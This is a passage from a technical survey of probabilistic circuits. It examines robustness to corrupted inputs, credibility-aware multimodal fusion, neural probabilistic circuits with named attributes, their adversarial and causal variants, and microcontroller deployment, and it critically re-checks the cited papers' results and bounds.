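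Across all three noise levels, PETER did worse than the plain circuit in 6 of the 21 tests with random flips, mostly by small margins. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs. On Movie, preparing for one flip reduced clean likelihood more than preparing for three did, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

PETER beats the 2022 method in 10 of the 21 adversarial tests, although Ciotinga and colleagues write that it wins most of them. It won six of seven tests with one flip, three of seven with three flips and one of seven with five. They suggest that this decline comes from the Circuit-Wasserstein distance, whose ball leaves out more of the damaging distributions as ε grows. However, the 2022 method performs worse than PETER outside the adversarial tests. On Plants with a budget of three flips, it scored −22.30 on clean rows and −28.76 on rows with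 random flips, both worse than the plain circuit.

The adversarial scores probably overstate how well both robust methods resist attack, because the flips target the plain circuit. An attacker who knew the weights of the hardened circuit could choose flips that hurt it more.

When training data are available, another option is to penalise sharp optima, where small changes in the weights greatly reduce the likelihood. In *A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits*, Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on 20 binary datasets, also with hidden Chow-Liu trees. It improved the test log-likelihood by 7.1% on average when the circuits were trained on 1% of the data, but worsened it by 0.3% when they were trained on all of the data. To avoid this decline, they propose a stronger penalty for the sum nodes with the sharpest local curvature.

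The PETER experiments measure likelihood and include no classification task or neural baseline. A higher likelihood for a corrupted row doesn't mean a better prediction, since the class probabilities may stay the same. The higher likelihood may also make corruption harder to detect. On Plants, three random flips lower the plain circuit's average log-likelihood by 11.80 but the hardened circuit's by only 7.15, so a user who watches for a low p(x) sees a smaller drop.

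## Combining several unreliable sources with a circuit

A circuit can also take the predictions of other models as input, rather than raw data. Suppose a system has to identify a digit from a picture and a sound recording. One neural network takes the picture and returns a probability for each digit, a second does the same for the recording, and a third component combines the two sets of probabilities. This is called late fusion because the sources are combined only after each network has made its prediction. *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits* (Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues, 2024) uses a circuit as the third component.

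Their circuit models the joint distribution P(Y, p₁, …, p_M), where Y is the class and pⱼ is the list of class probabilities from the network for source j. The input nodes for these lists are Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The combined prediction is the conditional distribution P(Y | p₁, …, p_M).

Modelling these lists is a much smaller task than modelling a joint distribution over pixels. With two sources and ten digits, the circuit models only two lists of ten numbers and the class. If the microphone fails, the circuit sums out the audio list like any other missing value and returns the class probabilities given the picture alone.

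Gradient descent trains the networks and the circuit together. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy of the combined prediction and the cross-entropy of each network's own prediction. Training also adjusts the circuit's weights to increase the joint likelihood. As with the random circuits, the likelihood term is meant to make summing out a missing list reliable.

### Credibility as the effect of removing a source

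Since the circuit can drop any source, it can also compute how much each one changes the answer. Sidheekh and colleagues define the credibility of source j as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the class distribution with the source and the one without it:

Cⱼ = Σ_y P(y | all sources) × log [P(y | all sources) / P(y | all sources except j)]

A source's credibility Cⱼ is zero if removing the source changes nothing, and it has no upper limit. Dividing each Cⱼ by the sum over all sources gives relative credibilities, which add up to 1.

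For example, take two equally common classes and two networks that each name one class. The image network is right 90% of the time and the audio network 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both name class 1, the odds are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, or a probability of 0.955. If the image network names class 1 and the audio network class 0, the odds are 9 × 3/7 = 3.86 to 1, or 0.794. Without the audio the probability is 0.9 in both cases, so the credibility of the audio when the two disagree is

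0.794 × ln(0.794 / 0.9) + 0.206 × ln(0.206 / 0.1) = 0.049

| Audio network | P(class 1), both sources | Image only | Audio only | Credibility of image | Credibility of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with image | 0.955 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.020 |
| Disagrees | 0.794 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.521 | 0.049 |

When the audio contradicts the picture, its credibility more than doubles, even though the audio is then wrong 79% of the time. The measure is therefore closer to influence than to credibility in the usual sense.

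Averaged over many cases, a source's credibility equals the reduction in the entropy of the class from adding that source to the others. Sidheekh and colleagues prove this in the conference version of the paper, *Credibility-Aware Multimodal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits* (2025). In the example, the networks agree in 66% of cases, so the audio's average credibility is 0.66 × 0.020 + 0.34 × 0.049 = 0.030. The entropy of the class is 0.325 given the image alone and 0.295 given both, a reduction of 0.030. The 2024 version had only a lower bound, equal to minus a conditional entropy. That entropy can't be negative under the theorem's conditions, so the bound is never above zero and adds nothing to the fact that credibility, like any KL divergence, is at least zero.

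The 2025 theorem assumes that the data follow the circuit's distribution. If the microphone breaks after training and the audio network starts to produce random outputs, it agrees with the image network half the time. Its average credibility then rises from 0.030 to 0.035, because the circuit still models it as 70% reliable. Its credibility would fall only if the circuit were updated to account for the fault.

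Redundant sources cause a different problem. If a second camera always gives the same prediction as the first, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a credibility of zero and the audio has a relative credibility of 1.

Sidheekh and colleagues propose two ways of combining sources. Direct-PC uses the circuit's conditional distribution. The credibility-weighted mean averages the networks' predictions, using their relative credibilities as weights. In the example, this mean is 0.88 when the sources agree and 0.85 when they disagree, while the correct values are 0.955 and 0.794. An average can't be more confident than the most confident network, so agreement between sources doesn't strengthen it. With the duplicate camera, all the weight would go to the audio, and the mean would pick the wrong class in most cases where the sources disagree.

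### Accuracy on four datasets

The 2024 experiments cover four datasets. AV-MNIST pairs images of handwritten digits with spectrograms of spoken digits and has 55,000 training examples. CUB pairs features of bird photographs with features of text descriptions. The experiments use a version of CUB with ten species, 336 training examples and 120 test examples. NYUD and SUN RGB-D pair colour images of indoor scenes with depth images and have 795 and 3,876 training examples, respectively.

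All the fusion methods used the same design for the networks that process each source and trained them end to end on the same data, so the neural baseline had the same information as the circuit. That baseline was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 64 units, which takes the lists of probabilities as input. The other baselines were a weighted mean with one fixed weight per source; TMC, which combines degrees of belief and of uncertainty by Dempster's rule; and noisy-OR, which gives each class the value 1 − Π(1 − pⱼ), as if each source could establish the class independently.

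Each cell below gives accuracy, F1 and AUROC in percent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen non-member.

| Fusion method | AV-MNIST | CUB | NYUD | SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 72.4 / 71.9 / 96.3 | 89.7 / 89.6 / 99.5 | 63.6 / 52.4 / 86.0 | 54.6 / 43.8 / 87.2 |
| Weighted mean | 66.0 / 65.2 / 95.3 | 91.3 / 91.4 / 99.4 | 64.1 / 59.2 / 91.0 | 51.8 / 41.6 / 90.2 |
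| Noisy-OR | 68.6 / 67.8 / 94.5 | 90.8 / 90.9 / 99.4 | 66.7 / 61.7 / 91.2 | 54.3 / 43.6 / 90.6 |
| TMC | 70.0 / 69.2 / 95.0 | 91.5 / 91.5 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 59.9 / 91.5 | 50.9 / 40.8 / 89.8 |
| Credibility-weighted mean | 70.4 / 68.1 / 94.8 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 99.4 | 68.5 / 62.0 / 91.5 | 58.0 / 45.7 / 91.3 |
| Direct-PC | 72.2 / 71.6 / 96.5 | 91.7 / 91.6 / 99.3 | 57.6 / 48.0 / 79.7 | 53.5 / 40.7 / 84.3 |

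Direct-PC matches the perceptron on AV-MNIST but does worse on the two scene datasets, and on NYUD it is the least accurate method by six points. Sidheekh and colleagues blame overfitting, which also affects the perceptron. The credibility-weighted mean has the highest accuracy on the three smaller datasets, but on CUB its lead over TMC is about one example out of 120. The 2025 version adds QMF, a method that weights each source by an uncertainty score computed from that source's own network. QMF ties with the credibility-weighted mean for accuracy on SUN RGB-D and has a slightly better F1 on both scene datasets, so a circuit isn't necessary for this kind of weighting.

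To test the credibility measure, Sidheekh and colleagues added noise to one source's predictions rather than to the picture or sound. They replaced each list p with λp + (1 − λ)n, where n is a random list of probabilities and a smaller λ means more noise. On AV-MNIST, as λ fell, the noisy source's credibility fell and the other source's rose. This result fits the theorem. But the circuit was trained on the noisy lists and could learn that they were uninformative, so the experiment doesn't show how the measure responds to a fault that starts after training.

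In a similar robustness test on CUB, the credibility-weighted mean lost the least F1 and AUROC of the methods compared as noise increased in one source. Sidheekh and colleagues plot these declines without giving numbers, and with 120 test images the curves must be fairly rough. Neither version of the paper reports expected calibration error.

### Calibration when one source is missing

In a separate study, *On the Robustness and Reliability of Late Multi-Modal Fusion using Probabilistic Circuits*, the same group (Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues) compared the calibration of a circuit with that of a perceptron, noisy-OR and a weighted mean on AV-MNIST. The circuit had the lowest calibration error, both on complete data and with one of the two sources missing. On complete data, its average confidence nearly equalled its accuracy. All four methods were somewhat worse calibrated when a source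 was missing. The study plots the calibration errors but doesn't give exact values.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a circuit can be better calibrated than a neural network doing the same job. The comparison is fair on complete data, since both models combined the same kinds of predictions and trained on the same examples. Fitting a temperature on the 5,000 validation examples might have removed much of the perceptron's calibration error, but the study didn't try recalibration.

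The comparison with a missing source is less fair. The circuit summed the source out, while the other methods received a list of zeros in its place. The zeros don't affect noisy-OR, because a zero leaves the product unchanged. A weighted mean with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 that loses its second source produces a list that adds up to 0.6, so its confidence can't exceed 60% unless someone rescales the list. The perceptron's training data was complete, so it included no lists of zeros.

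When one of only two sources is missing, one could instead use the remaining network's own prediction, but the study doesn't report how well calibrated that would have been. The circuit becomes more convenient as the number of sources grows, because ten sources have 1,023 non-empty combinations and training a separate combiner for each would be impractical.

Another test mixed uniform random noise into both the pictures and the sounds. The circuit lost the least F1 and had the lowest peak confidence, while the perceptron and noisy-OR stayed more confident. The study doesn't report calibration error under noise, so it is unclear whether the circuit's confidence fell by the right amount.

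### Letting credibility vary with the context

A circuit with fixed weights treats a microphone as equally reliable in a quiet room and on a busy street. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with C2MF, a system in which a neural network sets the circuit's weights for each input, much as in CircuITS. C2MF works as follows.

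1. An encoder for each source turns the picture or sound into an embedding, and a small network turns each embedding into class probabilities.
2. The encoders also process corruption masks, which record what is wrong with each source.
3. Another network combines all these embeddings into a context z.
4. A last network computes the circuit's sum weights from z, and the circuit combines the class probabilities using those weights.

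Credibility is again the KL divergence between the class distributions with and without a source, now computed with the weights for this context. In the earlier example, if z indicates street noise, the network can output weights under which the audio is right only 50% of the time. The audio then has no effect, so its credibility is zero and the answer is 0.9 whether or not the sources agree.

Tenali and colleagues built a benchmark called Conflict to test this. In Conflict-AV-MNIST, they replaced 70% of the training images of the digits 5, 8 and 1 with images of other digits, and 70% of the recordings of 6, 0 and 7 with recordings of other digits. They did the same in Conflict-NYUD, with three scene types for colour and three for depth. In the test data, they varied the share of corrupted examples in these classes from 0 to 100%. The table shows accuracy when all the parts train together.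 "Fixed" is Direct-PC, and "context" is the same method with weights set by the network.

| Corruption in testing | AV-MNIST: fixed | AV-MNIST: context | NYUD: fixed | NYUD: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.00% | 99.24% | 50.15% | 59.28% |
| 50% | 84.56% | 99.46% | 52.50% | 60.14% |
| 75% | 77.44% | 99.53% | 52.70% | 59.89% |
| 100% | 70.05% | 99.61% | 53.67% | 61.01% |

The abstract's improvement of "up to 29%" over methods with fixed reliability is a gain of 29.56 percentage points, taken from the last row for AV-MNIST. The relative gain is 42%.

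The fixed circuit's 70% accuracy is well below what fixed reliabilities allow. Always trusting the same source would do about as well, since three digits in ten have a corrupted image and another three have a corrupted recording. A better rule would use which digits can be corrupted in each source. For example, if the image shows a 3 and the recording is of a 5, the true digit must be 5, because the benchmark never corrupts the recordings of 3s. If the replacements come evenly from the permitted digits, such reasoning settles all but about a quarter of the cases, and guessing in the rest would give about 87% accuracy overall.

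The context method also had information that the baseline lacked. At 100% corruption, a mask that marks the image as corrupted means that the digit is 5, 8 or 1. This probably explains why the method's accuracy rises with corruption, though for NYUD Tenali and colleagues suggest instead that the added noise acts as a regulariser. But the context version of the credibility-weighted mean can only average the sources' predictions, so it can't use the mask's information about the digit directly. Its accuracy fell with corruption on both datasets, from 98.64% to 97.42% on AV-MNIST and from 58.00% to 56.07% on NYUD.

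Real data seldom come with a record of which sensor was faulty, so it matters in practice whether the method needs these masks. In a supplementary test on Conflict-NYUD, a network predicted the masks from the embeddings, so the system didn't need them at test time. That network was trained on the true masks, so training needs corruption labels either way. With predicted masks, the context method's accuracy fell from 59.12% without corruption to 55.71% at full corruption, and its lead over the fixed circuit at full corruption shrank from 7.34 points to 2.04.

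Tenali and colleagues also measured how often each method gave the clean source more credibility than the corrupted one. The context methods did better throughout, while the fixed credibility-weighted mean tended to favour the same source regardless of which was corrupted.

The study didn't measure calibration error, and its only baselines were fixed circuits without access to the masks. A neural combiner with the same context might have done just as well. C2MF also can't handle a missing source, as Tenali and colleagues acknowledge, because the network that computes the context needs every source. Handling missing inputs is one of the main reasons for using a circuit.

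### Documents as soft evidence

Alege (2026), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, applies a similar idea to text. The task is to judge something like a company's tax compliance (low, medium or high) from several documents that may contradict each other. The method, Latent Posterior Factors, uses a neural encoder to turn each document e into a Gaussian distribution q(z | e) over 64 numbers, with a larger spread for unclear documents. A decoder turns any point z into class probabilities. Averaging these over random draws from the Gaussian gives one number per class:

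Φₑ(y) = ∫ p(y | z) q(z | e) dz

The method raises each of these numbers to a power between 0 and 1 and enters the results into a circuit as soft evidence. The power is smaller for documents with a larger spread, so unclear documents count for less. The method assumes that the documents are independent given the class. When there is only one variable to predict, the circuit multiplies the prior by one factor per document, as naive Bayes does.

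Soft evidence should be a likelihood, but Φₑ(y) is a class probability and already includes how common each class is. Combining five documents this way therefore counts the class frequencies five extra times. In Alege's compliance data, 40% of the cases are medium and 30% are low. If the decoder has learned these frequencies, the extra counting alone multiplies the odds of medium over low by (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2. This is the same mistake as entering an expert's updated probability as if it were a sensor's likelihood.

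Alege tested the method on eight tasks. Seven are synthetic, including compliance, loan defaults and the severity of a diagnosis. Each of these has 900 cases, 135 of them for testing, with five generated documents per case. The eighth is FEVER, a real benchmark for checking factual claims against text, with 145,000 training claims and a test sample of 1,800.

The neural aggregator in the table is the closest comparison, because it receives the same document encodings as the circuit and learns how to weight them. The plain average also uses these encodings. Alege fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the joined text of all the documents, up to a length limit, so BERT had much the same information in a different form.

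| Method | Compliance: accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | FEVER: accuracy | FEVER: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 97.8% | 0.125 | 0.015 | 1.4% | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Neural aggregator | 91.1% | 0.273 | 0.040 | 6.6% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Plain average | 95.6% | 0.265 | 0.039 | 9.6% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| BERT | 97.0% | 0.069 | 0.011 | 3.2% | 95.2% | 8.9% |

On the compliance task, the circuit has the lowest calibration error, but BERT has a better log loss and Brier score. Their accuracy differs by one company out of 135. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated and 97.5% confident, its accuracy on 135 cases varies by about 1.3 points either way by chance, so the difference between calibration errors of 1.4% and 3.2% means little. The plain average is 87% confident and 96% accurate, and such underconfidence is expected when averaging sources that agree. On FEVER, the plain average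 and the neural aggregator are both better calibrated than the circuit, with the same accuracy.

In Alege's tests, the circuit's calibration depended on how strongly the method discounted unclear documents. The calibration error on compliance ranged from 1.5% to 61.1% as the discounting changed, while accuracy stayed between 96% and 99%. The error was about 18% with the default settings, and the figure of 1.4% comes from settings with very little discounting. These results contradict Alege's claim that the circuit's good calibration comes from its design and doesn't depend on later tuning.

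Other figures also call for caution:

- The introduction gives BERT's calibration error as 12.1% instead of 3.2%.
- The circuit's table of errors on compliance contains five mistakes, but the text counts three.
- A graph network among the baselines scored 15.6% on three classes, about half of what guessing would achieve, so it probably wasn't working properly.
- On 50 compliance cases, the language model Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 98% and a reported calibration error of 79.7%. Alege calls this overconfidence, but a model that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than a few points on average. With three classes, the most probable one has a probability of at least a third, so underconfidence can't explain an error that large either.

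The FEVER result is also hard to interpret. Alege notes that the best systems of 2020 reached 89% to 91% on the full test set, but in this experiment even the plain average of document predictions scored 99.7%. The sample, or the way Alege prepared the evidence, probably made the task much easier than usual.

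## A neural recogniser followed by a circuit

In the fusion systems, each network predicted the class itself. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, divide the work differently. A network takes an image and predicts attributes that people can name, such as the shape, colour and symbol of a traffic sign. A circuit holds the joint distribution of the attributes and the class. Write a for one combination of attribute values a₁, …, a_K. The class probabilities are then

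p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | a) × p(a₁ | x) × … × p(a_K | x)

The circuit supplies p(y | a), and the network supplies the other factors. The formula assumes that the image affects the class only through the attributes and that the attributes are independent of each other given the image.

Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to a sign being a circle rather than a triangle, and an 80% probability to it being red rather than blue.

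| Combination | Weight from the network | Class probabilities from the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.72 | Prohibition, 1 |
| Blue circle | 0.18 | Instruction, 1 |
| Red triangle | 0.08 | Warning, 1 |
| Blue triangle | 0.02 | One third each |

The probability of a prohibition sign is 0.72 + 0.02/3 = 0.727. Blue triangles hardly ever occur in the training data, so the circuit's p(a) for them is close to zero, but they still get a weight of 2%. The formula uses p(y | a) but not p(a), so a confident reading of one attribute can't correct a doubtful reading of another.

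It is also slow, because the circuit needs a separate evaluation for each combination. Entering the network's outputs as soft evidence would take one pass per class and would rule out the blue triangle. But it would count the attributes' overall frequencies twice, as happened with Alege's documents, unless the user first divided the outputs by those frequencies.

Chen, Yu and colleagues train the network on labelled attributes, build the circuit, and then fine-tune both with cross-entropy on the class. They build one version of the circuit with LearnSPN and write the other by hand, with one product node per rule ("red, circle and slash means no entry"), weighted by the rule's frequency. They compare both versions with an ordinary network and with a concept bottleneck model, which also predicts named attributes first but then applies a linear layer.

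| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Learned circuit | Hand-built circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 99.06% | 98.61% | 99.17% | 99.19% |
| German traffic signs | 99.94% | 99.81% | 99.89% | 99.94% |
| Celebrity faces, 127 classes | 36.96% | 16.55% | 33.74% | 31.73% |
| 50 animal species | 93.35% | 82.29% | 87.28% | 68.52% |

On digit sums, the circuits classify about five more test images correctly than the ordinary network does, and on traffic signs there is no real difference. On animals, the learned circuit makes almost twice as many errors as the ordinary network. But it does much better than the linear layer on the two harder datasets, so the circuit seems to be a good way to predict a class from attributes if one wants to use attributes.

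### When the attributes are wrong

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study the effect of slightly altering an image to mislead the network. They measure this effect by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

Let q(a) be the weight of a combination for the original image and q̃(a) its weight for the altered one. The circuit doesn't see the image, so p(y | a) is the same for both, and

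|p(y | x) − p(y | x̃)| ≤ Σₐ p(y | a) × |q(a) − q̃(a)|

Summing both sides over the classes leaves Σₐ |q(a) − q̃(a)| on the right, because the p(y | a) sum to 1 for each combination a. Halving both sides shows that the class distribution changes no more, in total variation, than the joint distribution of the attributes. Since the attributes are independent given the image, the change in their joint distribution is at most the sum of the changes in their individual distributions. Taking the worst alteration of each image and averaging over images gives the theorem.

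The circuit therefore does not make the combined model less robust than the recogniser. However, the proof requires only fixed probabilities p(y | a) that sum to 1, so it would also hold for a lookup table. Chen and Zhao contrast the circuit with the linear layer of a concept bottleneck model, which can amplify errors in the attributes.

The circuit also does little to correct the recogniser's errors. If an alteration lowers the probability of red in the example from 0.8 to 0.1, the colour distribution moves by 0.7 and the class distribution by 0.65, and the system now assigns a probability of 84% to an instruction sign. The system can recover only if p(y | a) for the wrong combination still favours the right class.

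### Pooling similar combinations

The robust variant uses the same network and circuit but changes the sum. It first lists the combinations that are common in the data and assigns each to its most probable class. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. If d is the smallest distance between common combinations of different classes, the radius is

r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

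The neighbourhood of a class contains its common combinations and every rare combination within distance r of one of them. With this radius, no rare combination can belong to two classes. The variant adds up the network's weights over each neighbourhood and multiplies the total by the sum of p(y | a) over the class's common combinations. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an example with three yes-or-no attributes, 111 is the only common combination for class A and 000 is the only common one for class B. Then d is 3 and r is 1, and the neighbourhood of A contains 111, 110, 101 and 011. The example assumes that the network gives each attribute a 95% probability of being 1, that an attack lowers this to 5% for one or two attributes, and that the circuit gives both classes equal probability for combinations it has never seen.

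| Attributes attacked | Probability of A, plain version | Probability of A, robust variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.929 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.479 | 0.093 |

The variant amounts to a majority vote here. It corrects one wrong attribute, but when two are wrong it gives the wrong class 91% confidence, while the plain version stays close to undecided. The plain version in the last row would better serve a user who relies on low confidence as a warning.

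Chen and Zhao bound how far the variant's answer can move by the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's total weight. If an attack only moves weight within neighbourhoods, this bound is zero, and the answer doesn't change however badly the network misreads single attributes. This is the clearest case in which the variant has the better guarantee. In other cases, the bound can be too loose to be useful. When one attribute is attacked in the example, the weight of B's neighbourhood rises from 0.007 to 0.093, so the bound is 11.8, although the answer moves by only 0.09. The plain version's bound is 0.9, and its answer moves by 0.41.

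They also state a general condition, differential privacy, which one can approximate by adding random noise to the images. Under this condition, an allowed alteration changes each attribute probability by a factor of at most e^ε. With B = e^(Kε) − 1, they bound the variant's movement by B and the plain version's by B/2 times the number of attribute combinations, or 500B for three digits.

This comparison is not valid. Under the same condition, each combination's weight changes by at most B times its original value. The original weights add up to 1, so the plain version's total variation is at most B/2, which is lower than the variant's bound. Chen and Zhao describe a case that is meant to attain both of their bounds, but some combinations in it rise from zero probability, which violates the condition. They add in their appendix that the variant's bound is at most 1/c times the plain one if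 every neighbourhood always has a weight of at least c. With ten classes, c is at most 0.1, so the variant's bound could still be ten times as large. The support for the variant comes from the neighbourhood argument and the experiments.

### The price on clean images

Pooling discards information. A rare combination that belongs to another class gets the same answer as its common neighbour, so even a perfect network and a perfect circuit would not always give the true class probabilities. Chen and Zhao derive an upper bound on this loss, but it takes the worst case over all classes. If the attributes determine the class, the bound equals 1, the largest possible value.

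The formula can also distort confidence because it sums p(y | a) over a class's common combinations instead of averaging. In the traffic-sign data, one class covers 12 kinds of warning sign and another covers only the priority-road sign. Suppose each kind has one common combination, and the network gives the priority neighbourhood a weight of 0.9 and the warning neighbourhood 0.1. The totals are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for priority and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 for warning, so the variant picks the warning class with 57% confidence. A network that is nearly certain of its attributes avoids this problem, which may be why the distortion barely shows in the clean accuracies.

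| Dataset | Concept bottleneck | Learned logic rules | Plain version | Robust variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of three digits | 99.02% | 98.54% | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Sums of five digits | 99.37% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| Synthetic faces | 99.83% | 99.45% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Traffic signs, 4 classes | 99.42% | 99.42% | 99.57% | 99.49% |

### Accuracy under attack

Chen and Zhao used three standard attacks: two forms of PGD and one of CW. One form of PGD limits the largest change to any pixel value, and the other two attacks limit the overall size of the change. In most tests, they attacked one attribute at a time.

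The strongest attacks brought accuracy on the attacked digit close to zero. On sums of five digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.11, the plain version fell below 40% accuracy under one PGD attack and below 60% under the other, while the variant stayed above 80% under both. The CW attack barely affected either version on three-digit sums and faces, and on five-digit sums only the plain version lost accuracy. On faces, the two versions did about equally well under every attack. Both versions beat the concept bottleneck model and the logic rules on digits and faces throughout.

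Traffic signs were harder because attacking one attribute also made the network's predictions of others worse. The network had apparently learned to use one attribute as a clue to another. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in these data is white. More attributes were then wrong than the radius of 1 allows for, and under strong attacks both versions lost most of their advantage. Training the network on attacked images reduced this effect and restored the advantage.

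The digit datasets suit the variant unusually well. Chen and Zhao used only ten of the 100,000 possible five-digit combinations, chosen so that any two differ in all five places. Any single digit therefore reveals the other four, and the variant can correct two wrong ones. In ordinary digit sums, changing one digit changes the correct answer, so the radius is 0 and the variant has nothing to pool. The full set of German traffic signs also has a radius of 0. Chen and Zhao suggest adding attributes to increase it, which would require more labelling.

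Robustness is of little use without accuracy, as one test shows. Raising the radius for five-digit sums to 5 made every neighbourhood cover all the combinations, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. At this radius, the formula favours a sum of 26 for every image, because three of the ten combinations add up to 26.

The attacks targeted the attributes rather than the final class. Attacking the variant's output would be a harder test, and so would comparing the variant with an ordinary network trained on attacked images.

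### When people correct an attribute

A model with named attributes lets an expert correct one of them before the model predicts the class. The plain version replaces the corrected attribute's distribution and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if someone corrects "not smiling" to "smiling", the probability of raised cheekbones stays the same.

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, pass the correction on to related attributes. They start from a graph of which attributes cause which and compile it into a circuit, much as Chen, Choi and Darwiche compiled their model of shapes. The circuit computes p_do(a), the distribution of the attributes after the correction but without the image. The system then combines this with the network's distribution q(a), in which the corrected attribute already has its new value:

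weight of a ∝ q(a)^(1−α) × p_do(a)^α

With α = 0 this is the plain version, and with α = 1 the image affects the result only through the correction. In the digit data, the second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases, and the other nine digits share the remaining 20%. Suppose an expert corrects the first digit to 3, while the network gives the second digit a 90% probability of being 7 and a 10% probability of being 4. The combined probability of a 4 is 95% at α = 0.9 and 39% at α = 0.3.

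Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on the error that is no higher than the plain version's limit if p_do is at least as close to the true attribute distribution as q is. That condition is most likely to hold when the network is unreliable, and the experiments fit that pattern. On images like the training data, all the models did about equally well. On other images, the causal circuit led on digits and slightly on two sets sampled from medical and biological Bayesian networks, while a neural model with the same kind of causal graph led slightly on faces.

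Turning the images upside down cut the network's attribute accuracy from over 92% to below 20% on digits, and from over 85% to about 50% on faces. The causal circuit was 23% ahead of the next best model with one of two digits corrected, and 24% ahead with two of five facial attributes corrected. After corrections, it was also the most accurate model on attacked images and on coloured digits whose link between colour and digit was reversed for testing. Before any correction, it uses the same formula as the plain version, and its accuracy on attacked images was relatively low.

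On the upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, so it was best to ignore the network's predictions for all uncorrected attributes. The gain came from unchanged regularities among the attributes. In the digit data, for example, a rule that adds one to the first digit and ignores the second is right 80% of the time. On familiar images the best α was 0.3, so a user has to know whether an image is familiar before choosing α. The experiments set α to 0.9 for all the unfamiliar sets, and Chen and Zhao propose using a detector of unfamiliar inputs to choose it.

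An expert who corrects a label reveals what was already true of the person in the photograph and doesn't change that person, so the right operation is ordinary conditioning rather than a causal intervention. Conditioning also updates the causes of the corrected attribute, whereas p_do leaves them unchanged. The experiments corrected causes before effects, and in that order both operations give the same distribution, so a circuit that simply conditioned on the corrections would have matched these results.

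### Traffic signs on a microcontroller

In *Probabilistic reasoning on microcontrollers for robust embedded AI sensing*, Leslin, Andraud and Morabito (2026) run a neural probabilistic circuit on an ESP32, a cheap chip with 520 KB of memory. A small network predicts a sign's colour, shape, symbol and text. If the circuit's highest class probability exceeds a threshold θ, the device marks the reading as safe. Otherwise, it marks the reading as uncertain and can send the image to a larger model elsewhere.

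The four attributes have 3 × 4 × 26 × 10 = 3,120 combinations, too many to evaluate one by one on such a chip. The system therefore sets every attribute probability below about 0.2 to zero, which usually leaves few combinations. It also replaces logarithms with 16-bit whole-number arithmetic. On the test set, the circuit then took 19 milliseconds, compared with 840 milliseconds using approximate logarithms and 17.6 seconds using exact ones. The network takes another 483 milliseconds, so the circuit adds about 4% to the running time. When no attribute value can be dropped, the circuit needs 400 milliseconds. The inference is exact only for the truncated probabilities, and up to rounding, although Leslin and colleagues call it exact without these qualifications.

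| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small network predicting the class directly | 95% |
| Attributes and circuit, θ = 0.5 | 99.1% |
| Attributes and circuit, θ = 0.8 | 99.9% |

Raising θ doesn't change which class is most probable, so the last two figures presumably cover only the readings marked safe. The first figure covers all signs. Leslin and colleagues don't report how many readings the system flagged, and they didn't apply a confidence threshold to the plain network. Rejecting its least confident readings would probably have raised its accuracy too.

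A threshold of 0.8 is meaningful only if the probabilities are calibrated, and none of these studies reports a calibration error. However, Chen, Yu and colleagues prove that, under the two assumptions behind the formula, the class probabilities' average distance from the true ones is at most the sum of the attribute errors plus twice the circuit's error. The gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than that distance, so a network and a circuit with small errors would together be well calibrated.

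The main weakness is the independence assumption. Suppose the network is 94% confident in each of the four attributes and is right about each 94% of the time. The formula gives the combination a probability of 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.78, and the device flags the sign as uncertain. But if blur or glare tends to cause errors in all four attributes at once, the combination may be right nearly 94% of the time. The system would then be underconfident by up to 16 percentage points, even though its confidence in each attribute is calibrated.

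## What the structural constraints cost

Every distribution over yes-or-no variables has a smooth and decomposable circuit, because one sum node can combine all possible inputs, weighted by their probabilities. With 100 variables, that sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. So the constraints don't rule out any distribution, but they can make a distribution's circuit too large to build. In practice, circuits of a realistic size also fit photographs and text less well than neural models.

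### An easy distribution with no small circuit

A small circuit can't represent a distribution whose marginals are hard to compute, because the circuit would make them easy. Poon and Domingos speculated in 2011 that, conversely, every distribution with easy marginals would have a small circuit. Martens and Medabalimi disproved this in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014) with a counterexample, the distribution of a random spanning tree.

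A spanning tree of m towns is a set of m − 1 roads that connects all the towns without forming a loop. There is a possible road between every two towns, and each has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the tree contains it, which makes m(m − 1)/2 variables. All spanning trees are equally probable, and every other set of roads has probability 0.

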